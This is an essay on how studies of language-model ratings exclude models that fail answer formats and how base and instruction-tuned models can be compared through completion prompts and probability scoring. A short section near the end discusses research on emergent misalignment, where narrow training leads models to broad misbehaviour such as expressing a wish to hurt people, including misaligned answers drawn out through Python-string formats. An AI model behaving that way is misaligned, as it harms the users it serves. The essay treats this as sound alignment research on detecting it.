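Chiang and Lee compared ways of asking ChatGPT to rate texts. They excluded all open models after finding that one, falcon-40b-instruct, could not "follow the instructions and rate the samples very well". It was then the best open model on a widely used leaderboard, and its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so the failure was not that of a base model. Chiang and Lee did not report how often it gave a valid answer. If it produced no ratings, they had nothing to analyse. But if it produced ratings that agreed poorly with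 people's, that was a result, and leaving it out makes language models look like better raters than they were.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had models continue English and Czech texts and measured how far the style drifted. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B in English, but left both out of the Czech part because neither produced "viable texts". They did not explain what counted as viable. Since both versions failed, the problem was probably the language rather than a lack of instruction tuning. The researchers wanted to compare base and tuned models, and Llama was the only model they had in both versions, so they could not compare two versions of the same model in Czech.

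In this study, the instruction-tuned models had trouble with the format. When the prompt was only the first 500 words of a text, base models continued it, while tuned models tended to summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it. The researchers solved the problem by adding an instruction to continue in the same style. If they had insisted on one prompt for every model, they would have had grounds to exclude the tuned models.

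### Exclusions in studies of moral judgment and preferences

The Moral Machine experiment asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Two studies that gave its dilemmas to Llama 2 differed on whether to keep the model. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) kept the model, which made a clear choice in 39,836 of 50,000 scenarios (about 80%). *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), which posed the dilemmas in several languages, excluded every Llama 2 model because up to 100% of their answers were unusable. It also excluded Falcon 40B-Instruct and Falcon 180B-Chat. It kept Falcon 7B-Instruct and MPT 7B-Chat, although so many of their sessions were invalid that some languages were missing from their results.

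A third study, *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), shows how much the prompt can affect whether models give valid answers. Its prompts assigned models personas, each a particular kind of person to answer as. The table gives valid-answer rates for some of them.

| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.0% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
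| Less educated | 97.1% | 98.7% | 75.9% |
| Progressive | 92.5% | 97.0% | 36.2% |
| Female | 94.6% | 97.8% | 17.1% |
| Male | 96.6% | 98.7% | 11.4% |
| Conservative | 97.4% | 99.8% | 7.2% |
| Religious | 89.9% | 94.1% | 6.0% |

A rule requiring 50% valid answers would have kept Llama 2 when it had no persona but excluded it under six of the study's 12 personas. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found a similar effect when a Llama model simulated European survey respondents. The parser could read 77% of the answers to third-person prompts and 99.99% of the answers to first-person prompts. The failed replies included computer code, lists of the points on the scale and continuations of the prompt. None was close to the length limit, so truncation did not cause the failures.

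*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested whether models give consistent answers to a 42-item questionnaire about their own wellbeing. In trials, most commercial models refused up to 80–100% of the time. The researchers therefore selected models by their willingness to answer, choosing three Claude models and Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, which they believed had not been trained to avoid statements about emotions or introspection. This was sensible, since a refusal can't be scored. But training that affects whether a model will discuss its wellbeing probably also affects what it says, so the results may not apply to the models that refused.

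Researchers also exclude models for reasons other than format. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether AI agents will pay to avoid killing animals. The researchers excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash for failing a control task involving rocks, and left Claude Sonnet 5 out of one comparison because of "inconsistent reasoning". Failing a control task is the better reason, because it can show that a model cannot do the exercise even when no animals are at stake. Sonnet's inconsistent reasoning, if it was about the animals, was arguably a finding about its moral behaviour.

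Some researchers exclude questions instead of models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of values in Europe, dropped every question that at least one model refused completely. One was about where respondents placed themselves between left and right, and another was about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. These were also the questions that people most often declined to answer. Dropping questions keeps all the models in the comparison but removes some of the most sensitive topics.

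Requiring a valid answer to every item can exclude nearly every model. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) collected answers to psychological questionnaires from 50 models, and about 95% of the answers were valid numbers. The researchers applied this requirement to each questionnaire separately, which left only two models for one of them. If failures were independent, a model that gives valid answers 95% of the time would answer every item validly on a 60-item questionnaire only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

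### The case for leaving models out

A base model may continue a question with more questions, because that is what often comes next in exams and questionnaires. If it does write a number, the number may not be a rating. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), on building an open AI search system, says that evaluations of base models have to use benchmarks that do not require instruction following.

A model can give a valid answer to every question without giving informative ones. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tested literary and linguistic analysis and included two base models, Ministral 3 14B Base and DeepSeek V3 Base. Both answered all 222 questions, but human assessors gave them 2.5% and 2.7% of the marks because their answers rarely contained the required analysis. The instruction-tuned versions scored far higher, although differences in prompts and length limits may explain part of the gap.

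Meaningless answers are harder to spot when they are ratings. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) used probability scoring to give six instruction-tuned models a questionnaire on five areas of morality, each with six items rated from 1 to 6. A model that ignored the questions and spread its probability evenly over the six digits would average 3.5 per item, or 21 per area. That is within a point of the averages for 1,282 Norwegians on loyalty (21.6), authority (22.0) and purity (20.0), though well below their averages on care (26.7) and fairness (27.0).

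The questionnaire also had two control items, one that attentive people rate low and one that they rate high. In the human sample, 92.2% of people passed both, and Andersen and Dichas excluded any model that was less likely to pass than that. This excluded three of the six models. Their profiles looked similar to the human one, so without the check, readers might have taken them for models with typical Norwegian values.

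Exclusion also matters less when a study is about the models people use. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so an evaluator who wants to know what moral advice users receive loses little by leaving out base models.

These are good reasons not to trust a base model's answers to a chat-style prompt, but weaker reasons not to try another prompt. They also do not explain many of the exclusions above, because Falcon 40B-Instruct, Falcon 180B-Chat and the three models that failed the Norwegian attention check had all been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations.

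### What exclusion costs

If researchers keep only the models that answer in the required form, their conclusions apply only to those models. This limit is easy to forget when a title or abstract refers to "language models" in general.

Leaving out base models also makes it impossible to tell which stage of training produced a result. Suppose an instruction-tuned model rates breaking a promise 6 out of 7. It may have learned this judgment from its initial training text or from its later training as a helpful assistant. Comparing it with its base model could help separate the two. The problem is particularly clear for Lee and Lim, whose claim is about what models can learn from text. Base models would test that claim most directly because they have not been trained as assistants.

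Including only models that answer in the required form can also create a false trend with model size. The invented example below has ten models of each kind. The ratings are those each model would give if it answered every question about how wrong certain acts are.

| Kind of model | Average rating, 1 to 7 | Valid-answer rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small, light safety training | 4.5 | 20% |
| Small, heavy safety training | 5.5 | 90% |
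| Large, light safety training | 4.5 | 95% |
| Large, heavy safety training | 5.5 | 99% |

Small and large models both give an average rating of 5.0, so size makes no difference. But an evaluator who requires at least 50% valid answers excludes the small models that fall below that threshold. The remaining small models average 5.5, and higher ratings are harsher, so the large models appear more lenient at 5.0. This false trend arises because the small models that comply with the format also rate more harshly than those that don't. If the excluded small models had been a random selection, the small models' average would probably have stayed near 5.0.

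In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), most models gave invalid answers about 1% of the time or less, but smaller models gave them more often.

Keeping every model can also produce a misleading trend. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) compared 52 models with people. They measured how strongly each of nine factors, such as age or the number of lives at stake, affected the choice, and calculated the distance between each model's nine values and those for people. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while those with 1 to 3 billion had distances of 1.2 to 1.5.

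A model that chose at random would have values near zero on all nine factors. Judging by the rounded human values in the paper, its distance from people would be about 1.1. The smallest Llama models were therefore no closer to people than this random model would be. They may have different moral preferences, or they may not have followed the scenarios. A control question with an obvious answer would help distinguish these explanations.

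### Format skill and the ability under test

Models can sometimes learn a format with very little training. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter model on a large collection of tasks and tested it on new ones. On classification tasks, the model gave a permitted label 27% of the time before this training and 97% of the time after training on one example per task. Its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%.

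Choosing a permitted label at random would have scored 42.6%, so most of the gain could have come from learning which answers were allowed. An evaluator who excluded the model before this training and included it afterward would have been responding to how well it followed the format, with little evidence that it had become better at the tasks. Passing a format check is therefore weak evidence of ability.

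Kung and Peng compared two trained models, T0 and TK-Instruct. T0 gave a permitted label only 65% of the time and scored 34.0%, below random guessing, while TK-Instruct scored 44.3%. When constrained decoding forced both to choose a permitted label, T0 scored 51.3% and TK-Instruct 47.1%, so excluding T0 for its poor formatting would have left out the better classifier. These models are small and old, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones.

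*Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which Qwen3.5-4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters, scored 0 out of 200. For 167 of the tasks, the scoring program looked for a final line beginning with "ANSWER:", which the model did not write consistently. Spot checks found replies with correct reasoning and answers, so the researchers had another language model extract the answers. The missing line does not explain the zeros on the other 33 tasks, so the model may also have had real difficulties.

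### What a defensible exclusion reports

Researchers should set the threshold for exclusion before they see the results, or they may exclude models whose answers surprise them. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) preregistered its threshold. The study used probability scoring and excluded any rating for which the digits 1 to 6 had a combined probability below 0.20. This rule removes single ratings, so a model can stay in the study even if it fails on some items. In the main runs, no rating of the original scenario fell below the threshold, including those from base models, which received an adapted prompt.

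A threshold can be too low to be useful. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) required at least 10% valid simulated answers per question, and every question passed. If 90% of the ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were missing, the lowest and highest possible means would be 5.4 points apart, out of a possible 6. A threshold of 90% valid answers would limit this gap to 0.6 points.

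Andersen and Dichas added their attention check only after they had noticed the flat profiles. This late decision is less worrying because, in all the conditions with one item per prompt, no model's chance of passing was between 37.2% and 93.8%, so any threshold in that range would have excluded the same models.

Readers also need the valid-answer rate of every model the researchers tried, including those dropped after a pilot. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, give a full account of their exclusions. They registered 21 models, six of which failed checks specified in advance. The other 15 completed the test, and 14 entered the main analysis. The researchers left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because a third of its answers stopped mid-sentence and its rank could have been anywhere from sixth to fifteenth, but they reported its scores separately.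 They had fixed the rule for detecting truncation before they looked at the scores, and they applied it to every model.

In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), 8,911 of the 9,000 planned answers were valid, 70 were malformed, 12 were lost to technical failures, 5 left an item unanswered and 2 had invalid values. The researchers read the malformed and invalid answers by hand and found no refusals. They kept the four groups of answers with the lowest valid-answer rates but marked them in the results.

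A report should describe what the researchers tried before excluding a model. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) notes that many apparent refusals to answer moral dilemmas were formatting problems, and that small changes to the prompt could have a fairly large effect on the response rate.

Andersen and Dichas first looked for a number in the generated text, then switched to probability scoring and tested four ways of ending the prompt. They also reversed the scale and told the models to answer as a typical Norwegian. This persona raised Qwen3-8B's chance of passing the attention check on the reversed scale from about 30% to 98%, but the three excluded models stayed between 17% and 33%. The paper's appendix includes the excluded models' profiles, so readers can see how human-like the profiles look and why the researchers did not trust them.

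## Matched tests of base and instruction-tuned models

Base models that answer chat questions badly can often still give ratings if the evaluator writes the prompt as unfinished text, puts worked examples in it, or reads the rating from the model's probabilities. These methods let an evaluator compare a base model with the instruction-tuned model made from it. The two share their initial training, so a difference between them should come from the later training or from the prompt. The prompt can cause a difference because the two kinds of model react differently to the same text.

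### Completion prompts and worked examples

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, used completion-style prompts to get facts from base models. To get the area of a lake, they listed a few complete sentences, including one that gave the area of Lake Victoria as 68,800 square kilometres, and ended the prompt with "The total area of Vygozero is". The prompt contained no question or instruction, but the examples made it likely that the model would continue with a number in the right unit and then end the line.

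Examples can also influence which answer the model gives. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six instruction-tuned models 414 questions from American opinion surveys. One prompt showed the format with a dummy question whose answer was "C". When the researchers took the most probable option letter as the answer, Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time. When the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a letter, it chose C 32% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the options, so their content could not explain the preference for C.

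Example ratings carry the same risk. If an evaluator shows a base model ratings of 6, 6 and 7 for other acts, the model becomes more likely to continue with a high rating. Khalil and Mourad reduced this risk by choosing numerical examples from across the whole range of values. Some of their questions had no answer, such as where a living person died, so they used "none" as the answer in about a third of the examples for these questions. An evaluator collecting moral ratings has no correct answers to compare against, but can test the examples' influence by changing their ratings and seeing whether the model's ratings change.

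A space at the end of the prompt can affect a model's answers. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, found that several base models performed poorly when a space followed the final colon, and often ended the text immediately. The study of malice and virtue described below added a space because its base model would otherwise have produced one before the digit. Whether to add the space depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so evaluators have to test it for each model.

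### A base model's rating, step by step

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* collected ratings from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. The model reads about a physician, Dr Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and either keeps quiet or reports it. It then rates statements such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). On the three statements about wanting to hurt or embarrass people, the instruction-tuned model's ratings were 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than those of human participants. The researchers used the base model's ratings to help test whether later training had taught the model to withhold a judgment that it still represented internally.

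The instruction-tuned model received a persona, the scenario, the scale, an instruction to answer with one number, the statement and the word "Answer:", all inside its chat template. For the base model, the researchers made these changes:

- They removed the chat template and the instruction to answer with one number.
- They added four example ratings from an unrelated survey: 6 for a true statement, 1 for an absurd one, 4 for an everyday opinion and 2 for a claim that a neighbour had lent a ladder to annoy people.
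- They ended the prompt with "Rating (1-6):" and a space.

Neither model generated any text. The researchers read p₁ to p₆, the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 as the next token, and calculated

M = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆

M is the digit mass, the share of probability that falls on valid ratings. R is the rating, calculated as usual in probability scoring by multiplying each digit by its probability, adding the results, and dividing by M. The table gives invented probabilities for one statement.

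| Next token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The digit mass is 0.80 and the rating is 1.76 / 0.80 = 2.2. Greedy decoding would have given a 1. If each digit had only a fifth of its probability in the table, R would stay the same, but the digit mass would fall to 0.16 and the study's preregistered threshold of 0.20 would exclude the rating. That threshold is lenient, because at a digit mass of 0.20 the model would begin four out of five sampled replies with something other than a valid digit.

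In a check before the main runs, the digit mass was 1.00 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.73 to 0.91 for the base model. However, the instruction-tuned model had the most complete failure, with a digit mass of zero on all 600 prompts for one control version of the scenario. In that version, Dr Bauer reported the fraud to the authorities and the text stated that he wanted to protect the patients.

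The check also included statements with obvious answers. The instruction-tuned model rated "Dr Bauer is a physician" 4.90 and "Dr Bauer is a fish" 1.00, and the base model rated them 5.48 and 2.30. Both models rated the statement about harm roughly one point higher in the scenario where Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague than in the one where he wanted to protect the patients. The base model therefore seemed almost as responsive as the tuned one.

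The researchers then wrote a larger set of texts describing 70 everyday events, with several versions of each that stated different motives. The instruction-tuned model rated a motive 2.3 to 2.7 points higher when the text stated it than when the text stated its opposite. The base model rated it only about 0.5 points higher. The earlier check missed this problem because it used only one persona and one scenario.

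This compression spoiled the comparison. To put both models on one scale, the researchers converted each rating to

index = (R − R₀) / (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the model's mean rating for texts that state the motive and R₀ its mean for texts that state the opposite. If R₁ and R₀ are 2.5 points apart, an error of 0.1 points in R changes the index by 0.04. If they are 0.5 points apart, the same error changes it by 0.2. The researchers called the comparison of the two models uninformative, although the base model had passed the test for digit mass. A high digit mass shows that a model is giving ratings, but the ratings may still barely distinguish one text from another.

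The study had to rely mainly on the instruction-tuned model. That model's internal signal for malicious motives was about as weak as the ratings, so the researchers found no sign of a withheld judgment. The base model's internal signal was no stronger, which fits this conclusion.

### Methods that penalise one kind of model

A test can require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took this idea from research on children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question. They tested each of 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding method and a less demanding one. In the more demanding test of word prediction, they asked the model which word was likely to come next in a passage. In the less demanding one, they gave the model only the passage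 and measured the probability it assigned to the right word. For reasoning puzzles, the model either had to write the answer or only had to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

The simpler method usually gave better results, and its advantage was larger for smaller models. Where answers were right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the advantage as the difference in log odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is accuracy. Suppose a small model scores 60% with the simpler method and 20% with the demanding one. Its advantage is ln 1.5 − ln 0.25 = 1.79. For a large model that scores 90% and 80%, it is ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.81. The link with size was statistically significant in three of the four domains, but not for a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

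Guessing may explain part of the result for puzzles. A model that cannot reason will sometimes choose the right answer from a few candidates by chance, but it will almost never write it unaided. Guessing does not explain the result for word prediction, where Hu and Frank compared log probabilities and found a clear pattern.

Their results suggest that a chat-style question can hide what a base model can do, especially a small one. Reading the probabilities of the option letters avoids this problem but can misrepresent instruction-tuned models. In the opinion survey by Wang and colleagues, Llama 2 7B's most probable option letter differed from its written answer on up to 66.2% of questions. Some of these mismatches were refusals. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the same model refused every question in the moral scenarios section, but an evaluator who read only the probabilities would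 have recorded an answer to each one.

*Look at the Text*, by a second group led by the same researcher, reported the effect on accuracy. Gemma 7B scored 50.8% on MMLU when Wang and colleagues read its text answers and 30.2% when they used its first-token probabilities. Guessing would have given 25%. The text answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the researchers reordered the options. For Mistral 7B, which usually began its reply with the option letter, the two methods gave nearly the same accuracy and were equally sensitive to option order.

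These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but evaluators can check newer ones by measuring the digit mass. If it is close to 1, as it was for the instruction-tuned Gemma 4, nearly every sampled reply will begin with a valid rating, so the probabilities describe what the model would write, at least in its first token. If the digit mass is low, evaluators need to read the generated text.

### One prompt for 41 models

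Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same completion prompts to 41 open-weight models, 20 of them base models and 21 instruction-tuned. The prompts were short stories. In one, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta then moves it to the fridge. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". In a matching version David is present when the wine is moved, so he knows where it is. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations:

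log odds = ln p(garage) − ln p(fridge)

A positive value means that the model favours the garage, which is correct only if David did not see the move.

This method gets an answer from every model, so none has to be excluded because of its answer format. But the log odds, like other probability scores, do not show how likely the model was to write either answer.

Fourteen of the models gave answers that reliably depended on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best model reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models did better, but instruction tuning had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for model size and the amount of training text.

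Because the completion prompt might have disadvantaged the instruction-tuned models, Trott and colleagues retested all 21 in their own chat formats. The user's message now ended with a question, such as where David thinks the wine is, and the model's reply began with "David thinks the wine is in the". Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the highest single score still came from the completion prompt. The gain could have come from either the template or the wording, since both had changed.

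The original prompt therefore lowered the instruction-tuned models' scores by only two or three points on average. That is too little to change the conclusion that none of them matched people, but it could matter in a close comparison with base models. Based on the averages given, the base models scored about 53%. This figure includes the older Pythia models, which had no tuned counterparts in the study, so the effect of instruction tuning can be measured only by comparing the matched pairs, not from the gap between 53% and 59.4%.

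Starting the model's reply for it is a useful compromise between a chat question and a completion prompt. The study of malice and virtue also used this method to find out which motives the instruction-tuned Gemma would name without a list. The researchers asked the question inside the chat template and began the answer with "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". The model named a malicious motive in at most 1% of its answers in each version of the Stephan scenario, compared with 8.5% to 16.3% for people. This agreed with the model's low numerical ratings.

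### Ranking statements by probability

An evaluator can also remove the question and the answer options altogether. Bondielli and colleagues had a language model turn each option of a multiple-choice question into a statement, much as one might write "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". They gave each statement to the model under test on its own and chose the one with the lowest perplexity:

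perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens in the statement. Low perplexity means that the model finds the text predictable.

The researchers compared this ranking with ordinary prompted answers for 95 models, from 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on almost 89,000 questions. Ranking accuracy rose slowly with model size and changed little with instruction tuning, while prompted accuracy rose steeply with size. Small models often scored lower with prompting than with statement ranking, but large models scored much higher. Prompting overtook ranking at a smaller model size for instruction-tuned models than for base models.

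Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into answers and has less effect on the preferences themselves. However, some of the improvement in prompted answers may be better formatting. They allowed 15 tokens for a prompted answer and counted a reply as wrong if it contained more than one option. A base model that repeated the list of options therefore scored zero on that question, which cannot happen with a ranking.

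An additional test with 51 models used a more common form of probability scoring, in which the model sees the question and all its options and researchers measure the probability of each option as a continuation. Accuracy rose with model size about as steeply as it did for prompted answers, with no significant difference in slope. The contrast in the main experiment therefore probably came much more from removing the question and options than from reading probabilities instead of text. If a paper reports only that it used "probability scoring", readers can't tell which of these two measures it means.

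Ranking statements by perplexity would be a poor way to collect moral ratings. Most models gave the two most probable statements nearly equal perplexity, so small differences in wording could decide the result. For example, a model might rank "Breaking a promise to a friend is very wrong" above "Breaking a promise to a friend is extremely wrong" only because "very wrong" is the more common phrase.

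### Identical prompts and tailored prompts

When both models get the same prompt, only their weights differ, but any prompt, whether unfinished text or a chat question, will suit one kind of model better. Tailoring the prompt to each model avoids this, but then the wording, examples and template differ as well as the weights. The study of malice and virtue had this problem, so it also needed texts with known motives to calibrate each model's scale.

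Testing a model with both prompts helps to separate the two effects. If the base model receives a completion prompt and the tuned model a chat prompt, the difference between their scores can be split into two parts:

base(completion) − tuned(chat) = [base(completion) − tuned(completion)] + [tuned(completion) − tuned(chat)]

The first bracket compares the two sets of weights under one prompt, and the second compares the two prompts with the weights held fixed. Khalil and Mourad had all three scores for four pairs of models on a test of 100 questions about areas. The last two columns of the table show the values of the two brackets.

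| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat | Due to weights | Due to prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

Both tuned Gemma 3 models did slightly better with the chat prompt than with the completion prompt, but much worse than the base models with either, so the chat prompt did not cause the loss. In the full competition system, which covered six kinds of fact, the base Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 with completion prompts, and the tuned model scored 0.568 in a chat-based system. Using the tuned weights in the completion system lowered the score by 0.085, about three quarters of the 0.116 gap. The same change of weights also lowered the score by 0.085 for Gemma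 3 12B, but by only 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and not at all for Gemma 2 27B, so the loss seems to depend on how a particular model was tuned.

Khalil and Mourad write that the tuned Gemma 3 27B "forgot facts". Their evidence is that, over repeated samples, the base model gave the correct area at least once for 95% of questions and the tuned model for only 69%. The gap could also arise if tuning made the replies less varied, so that the model kept repeating one wrong number. A fact missing from a dozen samples may still appear with another prompt or at a higher temperature. The results show that the facts became harder to retrieve with the prompts Khalil and Mourad tried.

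### A gap that the format may explain

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger advantages for base models, this time in mathematics. The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school problems, with zero and eight worked examples in the prompt. A model received credit for a problem if any of 20 attempts was correct.

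| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without examples in the prompt, the tuned Llama 3 70B trailed its base model by almost 33 points. With eight examples, the gap was 4 points. Eight solved problems cannot have taught the tuned model enough school mathematics to explain this change, so most of the original gap probably came from the way the researchers asked for answers. Another sign is that the tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters beat the tuned Kimi K2, which has about a trillion, by 17 points.

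The base and tuned models had also answered under very different conditions. The base models wrote freely, and a small language model extracted their answers. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in JSON. To get 20 different attempts from a base model, the researchers started each attempt with a different first token. For the tuned models, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05.

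Such a low temperature makes the attempts almost identical. Each token's probability p becomes proportional to p²⁰, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes about a million times as probable. The tuned models therefore had little more than one independent attempt per problem. Independent attempts are a great advantage under this scoring rule. A model with a 10% chance of success on each of 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of solving the problem at least once.

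The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers added examples, even though the sampling still differed. The JSON prompt without examples may therefore have contributed more to the gap than the sampling did, at least on these easy problems. A fair comparison would use the same sampling method, the same number of varied attempts and the same way of extracting answers for both kinds of model.

Munjal and colleagues also found that base models usually did better on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, but errors in the tables make this result hard to trust. Each base model's scores are identical in two conditions with different prompts. The base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, two unrelated models, also have the same scores as each other in six of seven categories.

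The grading program also affected the comparison. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, the base version of Qwen3 14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points with one grading program and by 0.8 points with another. Munjal and colleagues present their study as a test of the assumption that tuned models are always better, and they leave the use of identical sampling to future work. Their results challenge that assumption but do not show that instruction tuning damaged the models' mathematical ability.

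### Completion probes in alignment research

Alignment researchers also use completions. For example, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) includes completion-based probes. Completions are useful for studying emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, because they do not require a model to hold a conversation.

In a simple completion probe, a researcher might give the text "When someone disagrees with me, I want to" to the base model, the instruction-tuned model and the model after narrow training, and measure the probabilities of "listen" and "hurt" as the next word. The models don't generate replies, so the researcher doesn't need to filter out incoherent ones.

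However, a base model that gives "hurt" a high probability may be continuing the text as a story about a villain. The probe measures what text the model predicts will come next, which may differ from how it would behave toward a user. A completion probe can also miss misbehaviour that appears mainly in certain formats, such as the Python strings that brought out misaligned answers in the study by Dubiński and colleagues.

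### Choosing a method for the question

The best prompt depends on what the evaluator wants to know about the models.

| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do the weights encode? | Completion prompts with varied examples, or probability scoring, in several wordings | A poor result may mean only that none of the prompts worked. |
| What would a user see? | Generated text in the chat format, with ordinary settings and refusals counted | The result may depend on the wording and the system prompt. |
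| What did later training change? | Both versions of the model with both kinds of prompt, plus control items with known answers | The change may appear with one kind of prompt and not the other. |

A base model's success on a prompt is stronger evidence about what its weights contain than its failure. If it completes a sentence with the right area of a lake far more often than chance, its weights must contain some information about that area. Failure doesn't show that the information is missing, because another prompt might succeed. Similarly, a base model that rates every act near the middle of the scale might distinguish between acts under another prompt.

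The third question is the hardest, because later training can change how a model behaves in conversation without changing how it completes plain text. Suppose an evaluator obtains these invented mean ratings, from 1 to 7, of how wrong it is to break various promises:

| | Completion prompt | Chat prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 5.0 | 4.6 (12% valid) |
| Instruction-tuned model | 5.1 | 6.0 (99% valid) |

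Training seems to have changed the ratings very little with the completion prompt and raised them by 1.4 points with the chat prompt, but the base model's 4.6 with the chat prompt comes from only the few replies that contained a rating. When each model is tested in the format that suits it best, the rise is 1.0. The tuned model's ratings differ by 0.9 between the two prompts, so most of that rise is associated with the chat format. This may be a real effect of training rather than an artefact, because developers train these models to behave in a certain way as assistants, and the models may have learned to judge more harshly only in conversation.
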